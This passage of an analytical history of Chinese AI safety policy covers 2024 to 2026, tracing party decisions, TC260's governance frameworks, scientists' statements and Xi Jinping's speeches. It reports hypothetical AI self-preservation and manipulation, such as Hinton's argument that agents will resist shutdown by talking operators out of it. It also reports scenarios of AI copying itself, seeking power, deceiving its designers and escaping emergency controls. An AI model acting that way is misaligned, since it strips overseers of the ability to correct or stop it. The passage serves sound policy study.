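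Some of the signatories also made the argument to Chinese audiences. That month Xue told *China News Weekly* that worries about loss of control gave countries an obvious common interest, and compared possible global rules to those on aviation safety. At a round table hosted by a Chinese media platform, Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing academy, said that AI might lead to human extinction. He proposed spending at least 10 or 15% of AI research money on safety, well below the one-third he had just endorsed in the joint statement.

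### Two draft laws

Legal scholars were meanwhile drafting legislation to address similar concerns. In June 2023 the government had announced plans for a national AI law, and two groups published their own versions without waiting for an official draft. The first, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It proposed a new government agency for AI and a "negative list" of risky applications that would need prior approval.

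The second group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published its draft on 16 March 2024, five days after the Beijing meeting. Zhang's group dropped both the agency and the negative list. But its 96 articles included two provisions that bear on control:

- Article 50 treated foundation models above a certain size as "critical AI systems", which developers would have to register and test every year. The scholars left the size open.
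- Article 77 required developers of general AI to keep it safe through "value alignment" (training it to follow human values) and to report regular safety reviews to the government.

Concordia AI pointed out that the draft defined general AI by the breadth of its abilities, without comparing them to human intelligence. Article 77 might therefore have applied to fairly ordinary chatbots as well as to the systems that worried Yao and Xue. Article 95 left a larger gap by exempting free, open-source models. A developer could have escaped the alignment duty by releasing a model this way, although nobody can reliably recall a model once others have copied it.

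Neither draft had legal force, and the official law made little progress. The State Council listed it as "under preparation" in May. In July an official at the national legislature suggested that existing rules and small amendments might be enough for now.

### What the Central Committee decided

The Central Committee meets in full session, called a plenum, once or twice a year. The third plenum of each five-year term usually deals with economic reform, and the one in 1978 began China's opening to the world economy. According to the China Studies Centre's *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee of the Communist Party*, the committee normally issues a short communiqué first and the full decision a few days later. The 2024 plenum ran from 15 to 18 July, and the decision came out on 21 July.

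The decision contains about 300 reforms for officials to complete by 2029, most of them described in general terms. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, counted four mentions of AI. One is in a list of industries that the state will promote, another is in a list of areas for international cooperation, and a third is in a passage on the internet and public opinion, which calls for better management of generative AI.

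The fourth is the safety clause, 建立人工智能安全监管制度. In the party's official English version, it reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translated it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". But in BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024), it is translated as an "AI security supervision system".

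The surrounding text supports both "safety" and "security". Sheehan read the clause as being about large-scale threats because it appears in a passage on public safety, but the same sentence contains a promise to strengthen the cybersecurity system. An official who worked on network security could easily have read the whole sentence as an instruction to continue that work.

Even Sheehan's reading does not imply a concern about loss of control. Large-scale threats to public safety can come from AI systems that people are still able to stop, such as a faulty system that shuts down a power grid or a chatbot that helps someone make a virus.

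### The study guide and other explanations

After a plenum, the party publishes study materials to tell officials how to understand the decision. One such volume, which Interpret: China translated in part as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, came from publishing houses under the party's propaganda and organisation departments. The guide that explains the AI clause has more authority because its editors included Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, though they may not have written the passage on AI.

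*AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), a talk by a Concordia AI staff member, reports that this explanation places AI safety among public safety and national security issues, along with cybersecurity, biosecurity and natural disasters. It says officials should look ahead and reduce risks as far as possible. It also refers favourably to the European Union's AI legislation, some American safety standards and the international AI safety summits. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, the guide also says that development must not sacrifice safety.

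The reference to the summits is the best evidence in the guide of concern about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned about problems of control, at the first summit. But the EU's law and American standards cover many other risks, and a party writer could have cited all of this to show that every major power was regulating AI.

Other official explanations differed in emphasis. Sheehan found that an explainer issued with the decision mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". All three had appeared in the State Council's 2017 list of problems, and the explainer did not explicitly mention extreme risks from advanced models. An opinion article in the *People's Daily* was closer to the scientists' concerns, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose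 large models safe and controllable.

Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, which did most of the regulating, took a narrower view when he told Xinhua on 12 August what the plenum meant for his work. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, and named leaked personal information, false content and violations of intellectual property as the misuse to prevent. The CAC already dealt with all three as part of its ordinary work.

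At least at the CAC, *anquan* therefore kept its older meaning after the plenum. The leaders most likely approved a phrase broad enough for several purposes and left ministries to decide what it meant. The phrase would still have been useful to Yao or Xue, who could now present research on loss of control as a way of carrying out a Central Committee decision.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

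On 9 September, at a forum during the CAC's annual cybersecurity publicity week, the standards committee TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). TC260 turns cybersecurity policy into technical instructions for companies, and its earlier work included rules for removing politically sensitive material from training data. The framework's introduction presents the document as a way to carry out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and does not mention the plenum, which had ended less than eight weeks before the release.

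TC260 divided the risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. The two groups contain seven categories and 26 risks:

| Group | Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | Results nobody can explain; invented facts |
| Inherent | Data | 4 | Poisoned training data; leaks |
| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | Hidden backdoors; foreign limits on chip exports |
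| Use | Cyberspace | 5 | Harmful content; automated cyberattacks |
| Use | Real world | 3 | Accidents in transport or medicine; help with weapons |
| Use | Cognitive | 2 | Narrowed news feeds; foreign propaganda |
| Use | Ethical | 3 | Discrimination; changes to the social order; uncontrollable AI |

Uncontrollable AI is the last of the 26 risks, and TC260 covered it in one sentence, warning that with AI developing so fast, a future system might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try "to seize control from humans". *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by *The Straits Times*, identified the passage as the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework.

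The Chinese text is a little more cautious than TC260's own English version. It introduces the scenario with "it cannot be ruled out", where the English has "there is a risk". The English version also uses "loss of control" in a lesser sense, two pages away from the scenario, for failures caused by improper use or outside attacks in fields such as finance, energy and self-driving cars.

Placing the scenario under ethics is odd. The item before it concerns changing attitudes to employment, childbearing and education, which call for a different response from AI that copies itself. A system's ability to acquire resources and resist control also depends on how it works, so the scenario could equally have gone under inherent risks.

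TC260's remedy falls far short of the danger it describes. A table at the end of the framework lists technical measures for each risk. The only one for uncontrollable AI is to put efficient emergency controls on AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety. Such controls might help a hospital switch off a faulty diagnostic program, but they would do little about a model that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere, or one that began seeking resources inside a developer's laboratory. Concordia AI likewise found that few of the technical measures addressed frontier risks.

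Some of the general recommendations are more relevant to loss of control. TC260 wanted systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity to be registered, much as the Beijing signatories had proposed. It asked developers to test models in simulated environments and find reliable alignment methods, and called for emergency drills and more research into why models make particular decisions. It also said that organisations using AI in key sectors should keep it under human control and be able to switch quickly to manual methods. These measures assume that the system will not interfere with the people testing it or switching it off.

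Like the Beijing statement, the framework lists self-copying, power-seeking, weapons and cyberattacks as concerns. It omits the statement's fifth concern, a system that deceives its own designers, and adds self-awareness, which the scientists had not mentioned. A machine does not need to be self-aware to escape control, so this addition may come more from popular ideas about AI than from the scientists' argument.

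TC260 had already written about deception in February 2024, before both the Beijing meeting and the plenum. In a technical document on testing generative AI, it advised companies to watch for "long-term risks", including deceptiveness, self-copying and self-modification, as Ng described, but it attached no specific tests to them. In May it published a draft national standard based on that document that omitted the long-term risks. Some of them reappeared in the framework four months later.

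Given this order of events, the plenum probably did not introduce loss of control to TC260, China's standards committee. It may have encouraged TC260 to say more about the subject. But TC260 described it most vividly in a non-binding document and left it out of the draft closest to companies' daily obligations.

The framework is neither a law nor a formal standard. Colville, writing for the China Media Project that week, called it a roadmap or "even a wishlist", and described the scenario of machines competing for control as a "final flourish" on a long list of more practical worries. In *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework*, SESEC, Europe's standards office in China, expected new Chinese standards to follow the framework's main elements. An expanded version of the framework came out in September 2025.

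### Public discussion before and after the plenum

Much of the boldest public talk in 2024 came before the Central Committee's decision. At the Beijing academy's conference in June, the head of the start-up Baichuan compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs, saying it could cause human extinction. The head of Moonshot AI, another start-up, spoke of a model "possessing its own intentions". Both executives were building the systems they described. A year earlier, the industry figures at the Boao Forum had mostly played down such risks.

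The World AI Conference in Shanghai also preceded the plenum, in early July. Concordia AI classified its sessions by title and found that 15 of 107 (14%) dealt with AI safety or governance, up from 10 of 133 (8%) in 2023. The category is broad, since a title containing "law" or "ethics" was enough. Yao called for "provably safe" general AI, and Zhou Bowen, the new director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, also wanted much more safety research. The speakers were evidently not all repeating one position, since Gao Wen described general AI as a distant possibility, a calmer message than that of his 2021 paper.

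On 17 July, while the plenum was still meeting, Xinhua published an article about AI agents that might deceive people, get around safety measures and escape human control. It cited an American law professor and a paper by Yao, Xue, Hinton and others in *Science*. Xinhua's editors may have known what the plenum would decide, but readers did not, and the article did not rely on the decision.

After the decision appeared, experts and institutions kept returning to the subject:

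- On 31 July Wu Shizhong, a former head of the agency that protects state secrets, told an internet security conference that safety research lagged well behind research on new capabilities.
- On 3 September Beijing's city government set up an institute for AI safety and governance under Zeng Yi, who had signed the pause letter the year before.
- In November the *People's Daily* gave a page to three expert essays on AI oversight. One warned that AI agents might interact unpredictably, as trading programs do in a sudden stock market crash, or manipulate people's emotions.
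- In December 17 Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, made voluntary safety commitments that included research on frontier risks.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, discussed loss of control and AI help with weapons in several reports between September and December. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, two of the four sessions on AI concerned safety or governance. The 2023 conference had only one session on AI, which concerned neither, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

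The plenum's influence is clearest in writing about the clause itself. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025), an academic article built around the official phrase, appeared in January 2025 in a Beijing Normal University journal, in a column for studying the "spirit" of the plenum. According to the abstract, a supervision system would help modernise the state and release new economic growth. The abstract outlines who should govern AI and by what methods, but does not mention the danger that worried Yao, systems escaping control. Scholars could follow the leadership's cue on *anquan* without discussing that danger.

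Concordia AI counted about 18 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety in 2024, up from seven in 2023. The rate stayed steady throughout 2024, with no jump after July, so the large increase came before the Central Committee said anything about AI safety. Any effect of its statement might have appeared only in 2025, because papers take months to write.

### How quickly were views changing?

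When the decision came out, Sheehan called it the clearest sign yet that concern about AI safety had reached the party's top leaders. "Big deal, imho," he added in a post quoted by Bit Wise. In his 27 August essay, he concluded from scientists' warnings, the growth in research, the Shanghai conference and the plenum clause that Chinese views were changing quickly. But he wrote that it remained unclear which risks the leaders had in mind.

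Three weeks later, Sheehan went further in an interview with Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*. He said that "AI safety" in recent policy documents referred quite specifically to AI escaping human control or to very large catastrophes. He had noticed that some of the explanations used terms that officials had earlier applied to major industrial accidents. This supports his claim about catastrophes but is weak evidence for his claim about AI escaping human control. When Colville asked what the leaders understood about AI, Sheehan replied, "we don't really know".

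His case is strongest for the scientists, whose warnings had become more frequent and more specific, and who had signed detailed proposals. There were good reasons to doubt it for the government. The national science foundation's March 2024 call for research on AI methods included a section on safety, but Concordia AI found that the projects described there were much the same as in the previous two years and mostly concerned poisoned data and other attacks on models.

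Binding regulation still mainly covered content. Companies registered 238 generative AI services with the authorities in 2024, after tests that covered political content, discrimination and similar matters. Businesspeople at the Shanghai conference told Sheehan that the CAC was still constantly testing their models and adjusting what it considered unacceptable. No comparable procedure checked whether a model could copy itself or deceive its developers.

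Concordia AI thought the government would certainly carry out the plenum's instruction, but could not tell whether this would mean a law, a new institution or only more standards. The first sign came in January 2025, when TC260 published a draft list of standards it might write, including some on loss of control.

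## 2025: Xi Jinping's "unprecedented" risks and the second framework

In January 2025, the month TC260 published its list, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed Chinese laboratories could compete with the best American ones. Within weeks, Xi and Premier Li Qiang had each met DeepSeek's chief executive (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025). If Chinese leaders had thought of dangerous models as a distant, mainly American problem, R1 gave them a reason to reconsider, as well as a success to promote. In April, Xi talked about both the danger and the success.

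### The April study session

On 25 April the Politburo held its second study session on AI, more than six years after the first. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. According to the translation in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said after the lecture that AI brings an unprecedented opportunity but also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He wanted officials to write laws and ethical standards faster, and to build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response".

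"Unprecedented" is a fair translation, though Xinhua's Chinese text uses different words to describe the opportunities (前所未有, roughly "never seen before") and the risks (前所未遇, "never encountered before").

In 2018 Xi had asked for work to prevent potential risks, but Xinhua's account included little detail on how. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI told DigiChina that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented. They also thought it unusual for such a high-level text to include a whole paragraph on safety. They were more cautious about the three systems, because the 2021 ethical norms and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025 had described similar ones. Governments also want monitoring, warning and response for floods and epidemics, so the list doesn't show which AI risks Xi had in mind.

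The paragraph on risk is the shortest of the six that report Xi's remarks, and makes up about a tenth of the summary's Chinese text. The headline is about self-reliance and practical applications. Xi asked for breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software, more computing infrastructure, open sharing of data, tax and procurement policies to help the industry, and AI education at every level. Length is a crude measure of emphasis, since the official topic was the "development and supervision" of AI and Xi also mentioned better regulation in his opening remarks. But the summary contains many more instructions about building AI than about restraining it.

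Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the sentence Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed since 2018, and noted that the summary did not mention chatbots, agents or superintelligence. Both are right about the text, because Xi described the danger as greater than before and named some measures for dealing with it, but was as vague about the danger itself as in 2018.

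The choice of lecturer is only slightly more informative. According to an anonymous analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, party staff pick an expert and work with them until the lecture fits the leader's priorities, with as many as three rehearsals. One professor who lectured in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare.

Zheng specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition, which Toner took as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newest models. The ChinaTalk analyst pointed out that the only two people to have briefed the Politburo on AI had both spoken publicly about its risks. Zheng called AI a double-edged sword and noted that technology had caused disasters before. Gao Wen, who gave the 2018 briefing, published a much more specific warning three years later.

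### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Some of China's best-known AI experts asked for early warning of dangerous AI in February 2025, two months before Xi did. They made the request in Paris at the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, held alongside an international AI summit. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister of foreign affairs who had signed the 2024 red lines, presented the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Britain and the United States had announced the first such institutes in November 2023 to study and test advanced models.

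The Association is a coalition, and its website named eight member institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Singer and colleagues thought one of the less obvious members, an industrial research centre under the industry ministry, might be there to balance the safety experts. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, two more signatories of the red lines, were on the launch programme. Yao had told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that people would be "eliminated" by AI if they did nothing.

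The idea of a Chinese safety institute had been public for months. Several Chinese speakers at the Beijing academy's June 2024 conference had liked it. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that same month, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations bearing nearly the same name the Association later took. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role. Meanwhile, ten members, including the United States and the European Union, formed an international network of safety institutes without China.

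That exclusion probably explains much of the government's interest. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government gave its support mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. They found no sign that the Association had its own staff or budget or tested models itself, though some of its members did test them.

The founders were much more explicit about catastrophe than any Chinese leader had been. They presented a document in Paris with six proposals. The third called on scientists and governments to agree on red lines and, in the English version, which Singer and colleagues reprinted, to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence. The Chinese version mentions the same risks but calls only for early warning, without thresholds. The difference matters because setting a threshold means deciding in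 advance how much danger is unacceptable.

The Association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. When the Association launched, its website was only in English, and DigiChina found just a few references to the group on Chinese social media. It was evidently set up to address foreigners, and it must have done little at first to widen discussion among the Chinese public.

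It may have had more influence on the leadership. The ChinaTalk analyst thought Xi's remarks in April were closer to the Paris document than to earlier policy statements, and took this as a sign that Yao's and Xue's thinking was gaining support at the top of the party. The Chinese texts are only weak evidence for this. On this point they share one word, 预警 ("early warning"), a common term in emergency planning. The April summary does not mention the catastrophic and existential risks that made the Paris passage remarkable.

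Xi could also have picked up the word in other ways. Xue has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently on emergency management in 2019, so he could have influenced the leaders' vocabulary long before the Association existed. And if the April session took as long to prepare as the one in 2013, party staff would have started work before the Paris launch.

It is also doubtful that Xi was borrowing from scientists when he said that AI could be an "international public good". Singer connected the phrase to Xue and other scientists, who had described AI safety as a "global public good", meaning that every country gains when one country reduces a shared danger. But as the ChinaTalk analyst noted, Xi was talking about the benefits of AI, in a paragraph on sharing technology with developing countries.

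If the founders did influence the summary, they already had official backing. On 10 February Fu told an audience in Paris that China had set up the network "with government support", according to Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), an account from the university centre she leads. Xue had chaired a national committee on AI since well before that, and Xi had sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. Their warnings were also older than the Association. The leaders would then have taken up something that trusted advisers had been telling them, which is a narrow kind of anticipation and would show little about the effect of newspapers or internet users.

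### Li Qiang and Hinton in Shanghai

July brought a better opportunity for public discussion, when Geoffrey Hinton attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai on his first visit to China. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described the conference as almost exclusively domestic until that year.

Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference on 26 July. He said that however the technology evolves, "it should be harnessed and controlled by humanity", according to the official report as translated by Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. This was milder than his remark at Davos in 2024, when he called human control a red line. He spent much more of the speech on spreading AI through the economy, helping poorer countries use it, and a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization.

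The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which begins with Xi's pairing of unprecedented opportunities and risks from the April study session. Three months later, his sentence was becoming a standard opening. The plan devotes one of its 13 points to safety, calling for risk assessments, sharing information about threats, and emergency response, but it does not describe a system that resists control.

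Hinton did describe one in his keynote the same day. His argument has three steps:

- People are building AI agents to carry out tasks. An agent will want to survive, because it can't finish a task if someone shuts it down.
- It will also want more control, which helps with almost any task.
- Once agents are much more intelligent than people, switching them off will not work, because they will talk their operators out of it as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old.

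In *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC in Shanghai*, a report for the business news service Yicai, Jin and Qian (2025) quoted Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub, which makes a charming pet until it grows up. An owner can get rid of the tiger or train it not to attack, but Hinton thought people could no longer get rid of AI. He had no doubt that countries would share any good method of preventing a takeover, because none of them wants AI to take over. Such sharing works only if a country can explain how to make AI benevolent without also revealing how to make it more powerful.

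The warning also appeared in Chinese. On 29 July *China Electronics News*, an industry newspaper, reported Hinton as saying that general AI carried a risk of *shikong* and might bring disaster. Here the word meant loss of control in the full sense, a year before Xi used it about AI. Song and Chen (宋 and 陈, 2025), in *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态*, reported the warning without softening it or citing a critic. But they gave it only one paragraph, well down the article, after a longer explanation of Hinton's views on how language models work. The companion article was about smart glasses, robots and cancer screening.

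In 2023 *Global Times* had quoted frightening statements from foreigners and calming ones from Chinese experts. That split was less clear in Song and Chen's article. Yao told the conference that general AI seemed to be arriving faster than people had imagined, which made safety more important. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted safety built into systems from the start, much as an immune system is part of the body. Zheng Nanning, who had lectured the Politburo in April, talked about the stages of AI's development and looked forward to general AI.

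The Chinese scientists had gone further the evening before, when Yao and others presented the Shanghai Consensus, a statement that Hinton and more than 20 experts had signed at another of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It responded to recent experiments in which AI systems had deceived people. The signatories wanted developers to test models thoroughly before release, with outside checks, and to tell governments if a model crossed a danger threshold, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. They also called for an international body to coordinate red lines that countries could verify, but did not propose a pause.

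Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025), a report on the city's website, described a dialogue between Hinton and Zhou. In September the website also covered the opposite view, in a report on a speech in Shanghai by Richard Sutton, another winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reported that Sutton called fear of AI "exaggerated" and said that some of the people stoking it stood to benefit. City officials apparently had no objection to publicising either Hinton or Sutton, and may have cared more about attracting famous scientists than about which of them was right.

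In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), Dong Ting, a researcher at Fu Ying's centre, described scientists and policymakers from several countries nodding gravely at Hinton's speech. She wrote that their apparent consensus hid a "profound paradox" in how the world governs AI.

### The second framework

Four days after Sutton's speech, TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework with the national computer emergency response centre. Jiang reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (*China Daily*, 2025) that the preface described technical breakthroughs as "beyond expectation". The preface named powerful reasoning models and small open-source models that almost anyone could run, so R1 and its successors had evidently impressed the standards committee, as they had the Politburo.

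| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of risks | From the technology; from its use | Adds wider effects on society and the environment |
| How AI might escape control | Through fast development | Through a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence |
| Main remedy | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
| Principle on loss of control | None | Trustworthy use and preventing loss of control |
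| Grading | AI systems | Risks, on five levels up to "extremely serious" |

The scenario of an AI system competing with people for control is largely the same as in 2024, but TC260 added that this competition might follow a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence. The addition is important because regulators can test each model and tighten the rules as they go if abilities grow steadily, but after a sudden leap, earlier tests are of little use and the system may already be able to evade human control.

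TC260 did not take this idea very far. It graded risks by a system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it, but a leap in intelligence could suddenly make the first grade wrong. Circuit breakers are better than the single measure in version 1.0, provided that someone triggers them before the system has spread to other computers. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 comes closer to addressing the problem by calling for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision.

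Some mentions of lost control in the document concern people misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control. TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" concerning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where terrorists could learn from a chatbot that does what they ask. One proposed remedy is to remove sensitive material from training data.

Chinese experts explained the new version in unusually strong terms. In a commentary that the CAC published on its website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which he called a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He described national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival as the bottom line. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in another commentary that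 the new principle had to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

A year earlier, the head of the CAC had explained AI safety as a matter of leaked data, false content and stolen intellectual property, but now his agency was publishing an argument about human survival. Wang was not an official, and his laboratory belonged to the Association, so he came from the group that was already most worried, but the CAC still chose to post the article. Anyone who wanted to write about extinction could now cite the website of the country's main internet regulator, which would probably reassure a cautious editor more than a vague phrase from the Politburo.

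Sheehan and Singer concluded in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that the framework was meant mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers, rather than foreigners. Both versions did come with an English translation, and TC260 tied the first to Xi's international governance initiative. But it released the second during China's domestic cybersecurity week, a week before a United Nations meeting that would have been the obvious place to impress other governments. Experts from government institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei had also helped write the second version.

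They also doubted that loss of control had become the party's top concern. The framework lists nearly 30 risks without making clear which the leadership considers most important. Until then, the main purpose of China's binding AI rules had been to control politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer didn't expect this to change.

### From a list of risks to a list of standards

The framework is not binding, so its effect depends on what TC260 does next. TC260 published the draft list, the AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), in January 2025, only four months after the first framework. It was a plan for turning that framework into technical standards that companies could follow. By October, TC260 had finished some of the standards, and they had come into effect. The ones that Sheehan and Singer mentioned were about labelling AI-generated content, which the CAC already regulated.

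Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard for sorting AI risks into levels. SESEC gave the standard's title as *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. Regulators in fields such as finance or medicine could then adapt the levels to their own rules.

The standard might eventually turn worries about runaway AI into a duty for companies. A developer whose system fell into the highest level could face stricter tests or have to install a circuit breaker. But the title refers to applications, and a standard written for hospitals and banks might not cover an experimental model that a company has not yet released. Hinton, who compared AI to a tiger cub, thought people had to train it at that early stage.

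## 2026: Xi Jinping names loss of control

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries". The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which had discussed loss of control in several reports in late 2024. In Xinhua's summary, translated by Interpret: China, Xi told officials to balance development with security and "guard against related risks", which Xinhua did not name.

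Four months later, *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, printed the speech itself, Xi's *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026). The sentence about risks is longer in the Chinese text, which the *Global Times* website posted on 31 May. Xi wanted officials to prepare for "technology getting out of control" (技术失控), breaches of ethics and abuse of data.

Either Xinhua left this phrase out in January or Xi's staff added it before publication. If Xinhua left it out, then its report on the April 2025 AI session, which named no specific dangers, is also only weak evidence that nobody there mentioned any.

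Xi was speaking about a group of technologies: quantum computing, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion power, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines. That is why Arcesati dated Xi's first mention of loss of control as an AI risk to July. *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries*, by the industry minister, Li Lecheng (2026), affirmed Xi's article. It ran on page 9 of the *People's Daily* on 1 June, the day the *Qiushi* issue came out.

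### The Five-Year Plan and the agent guidelines

In March the government published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counted 30 mentions of AI in it. The plan calls for managing risk throughout an AI system's life, through "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". These are almost exactly the three systems Xi asked for in April 2025. The plan's only examples of dangers are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

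The plan also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", using the same ambiguous Chinese term for general AI that the Politburo used in 2023. Concordia AI considered the wording cautious because it implies no date or preferred method. But the search for general AI was now part of the national plan, so anyone calling for a pause had one more official document to argue against.

Some people at the March meetings were more specific about the danger. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities and wide permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Zhou Hongyi of 360, who had thought in 2023 that it was too early to worry, warned of "hacker agents". Both men, who run companies that sell protection against such attacks, recommended using AI for defence. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed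 in the *People's Daily* that government departments hold regular drills for AI emergencies. Li Lecheng told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people".

Zeng Yi and Xue Lan discussed superintelligence on 29 April in an online panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng said nobody had a practical way to keep a superintelligent system safe enough to rule out catastrophe, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American non-profit that warns about superintelligence. Xue complained that international agreements on AI were fragmented.

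In May the CAC and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities, The Straits Times reported. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards. Users should keep the final say over the agent's autonomous decisions.

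Here "loss of control" seems to cover anything an agent does that its operator did not want, from deleting the wrong files to resisting an order to stop. The rule on final decisions is also hard to apply, because people use agents largely to avoid approving every step. Users keep the final say if they can cancel a purchase, but not if they learn of a cyberattack afterwards. Even so, regulators had written about agents and loss of control roughly two months before Xi's speech.

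### The wording of the July speech

On 17 July, Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time. The government published his full speech in Chinese and English. Early in the speech, he asked four questions about the age of AI, starting with how people should get along with machines that had begun to think. In the Mao era, editors at Sun Yat-sen University had condemned belief in thinking machines as reactionary.

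Three expressions in the bilingual text matter most for loss of control:

| Subject | Chinese | Official English | More literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | the more promptly people must improve measures against loss of control |
| Sources of risk | 各类内生和衍生风险 | "various types of inherent and secondary risks" | all kinds of risks that arise within AI or derive from it |
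| Human control | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | the same |

The sentence on loss of control comes near the end. In the Chinese, Xi said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve their safeguards. The official English version keeps the reference to speed but loses this link. Xi did not suggest slowing AI development. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, a gentler image than the "runaway wild horse" that China's ambassador Zhang Jun warned of at the United Nations in 2023.

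The other two expressions come from the second of Xi's four main points. He called AI a "trusted tool" and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He then objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others, an obvious complaint about American restrictions. Much of the rest concerned economic growth, open-source software and help for developing countries, including 5,000 training places over five years.

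MIRI opened its memo with the speech and described it as a warning that AI could escape human control. That is stronger than what Xi said. He asked for measures to prevent a loss of control, but did not say how one might happen or how likely it was.

### What specialists thought Xi meant

In her DigiChina entry, Arcesati suggested that the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" could mean Xi was worried that flaws in a model's design might make it behave unpredictably.

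However, TC260 had used the Chinese word for "inherent" (内生) since 2024 for more ordinary problems, such as poisoned data and results nobody can explain. In the week of the January study session, Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a conference in Chengdu that generative AI had inherent flaws. Ma Jun of *Global Times* reported his explanation that the computers running a model will always have vulnerabilities and that the model's output will inevitably include made-up facts. Neither problem involves a system that resists its operators. Xi's use of the word is therefore consistent with concern about alignment but is weak evidence of it.

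Arcesati also cited an essay that *Qiushi* had published the day before the speech. She thought it pointed to a broad idea of human control that includes people's own judgement, agency and power. She noted that Western debates focus more on the danger that superintelligence might end humanity.

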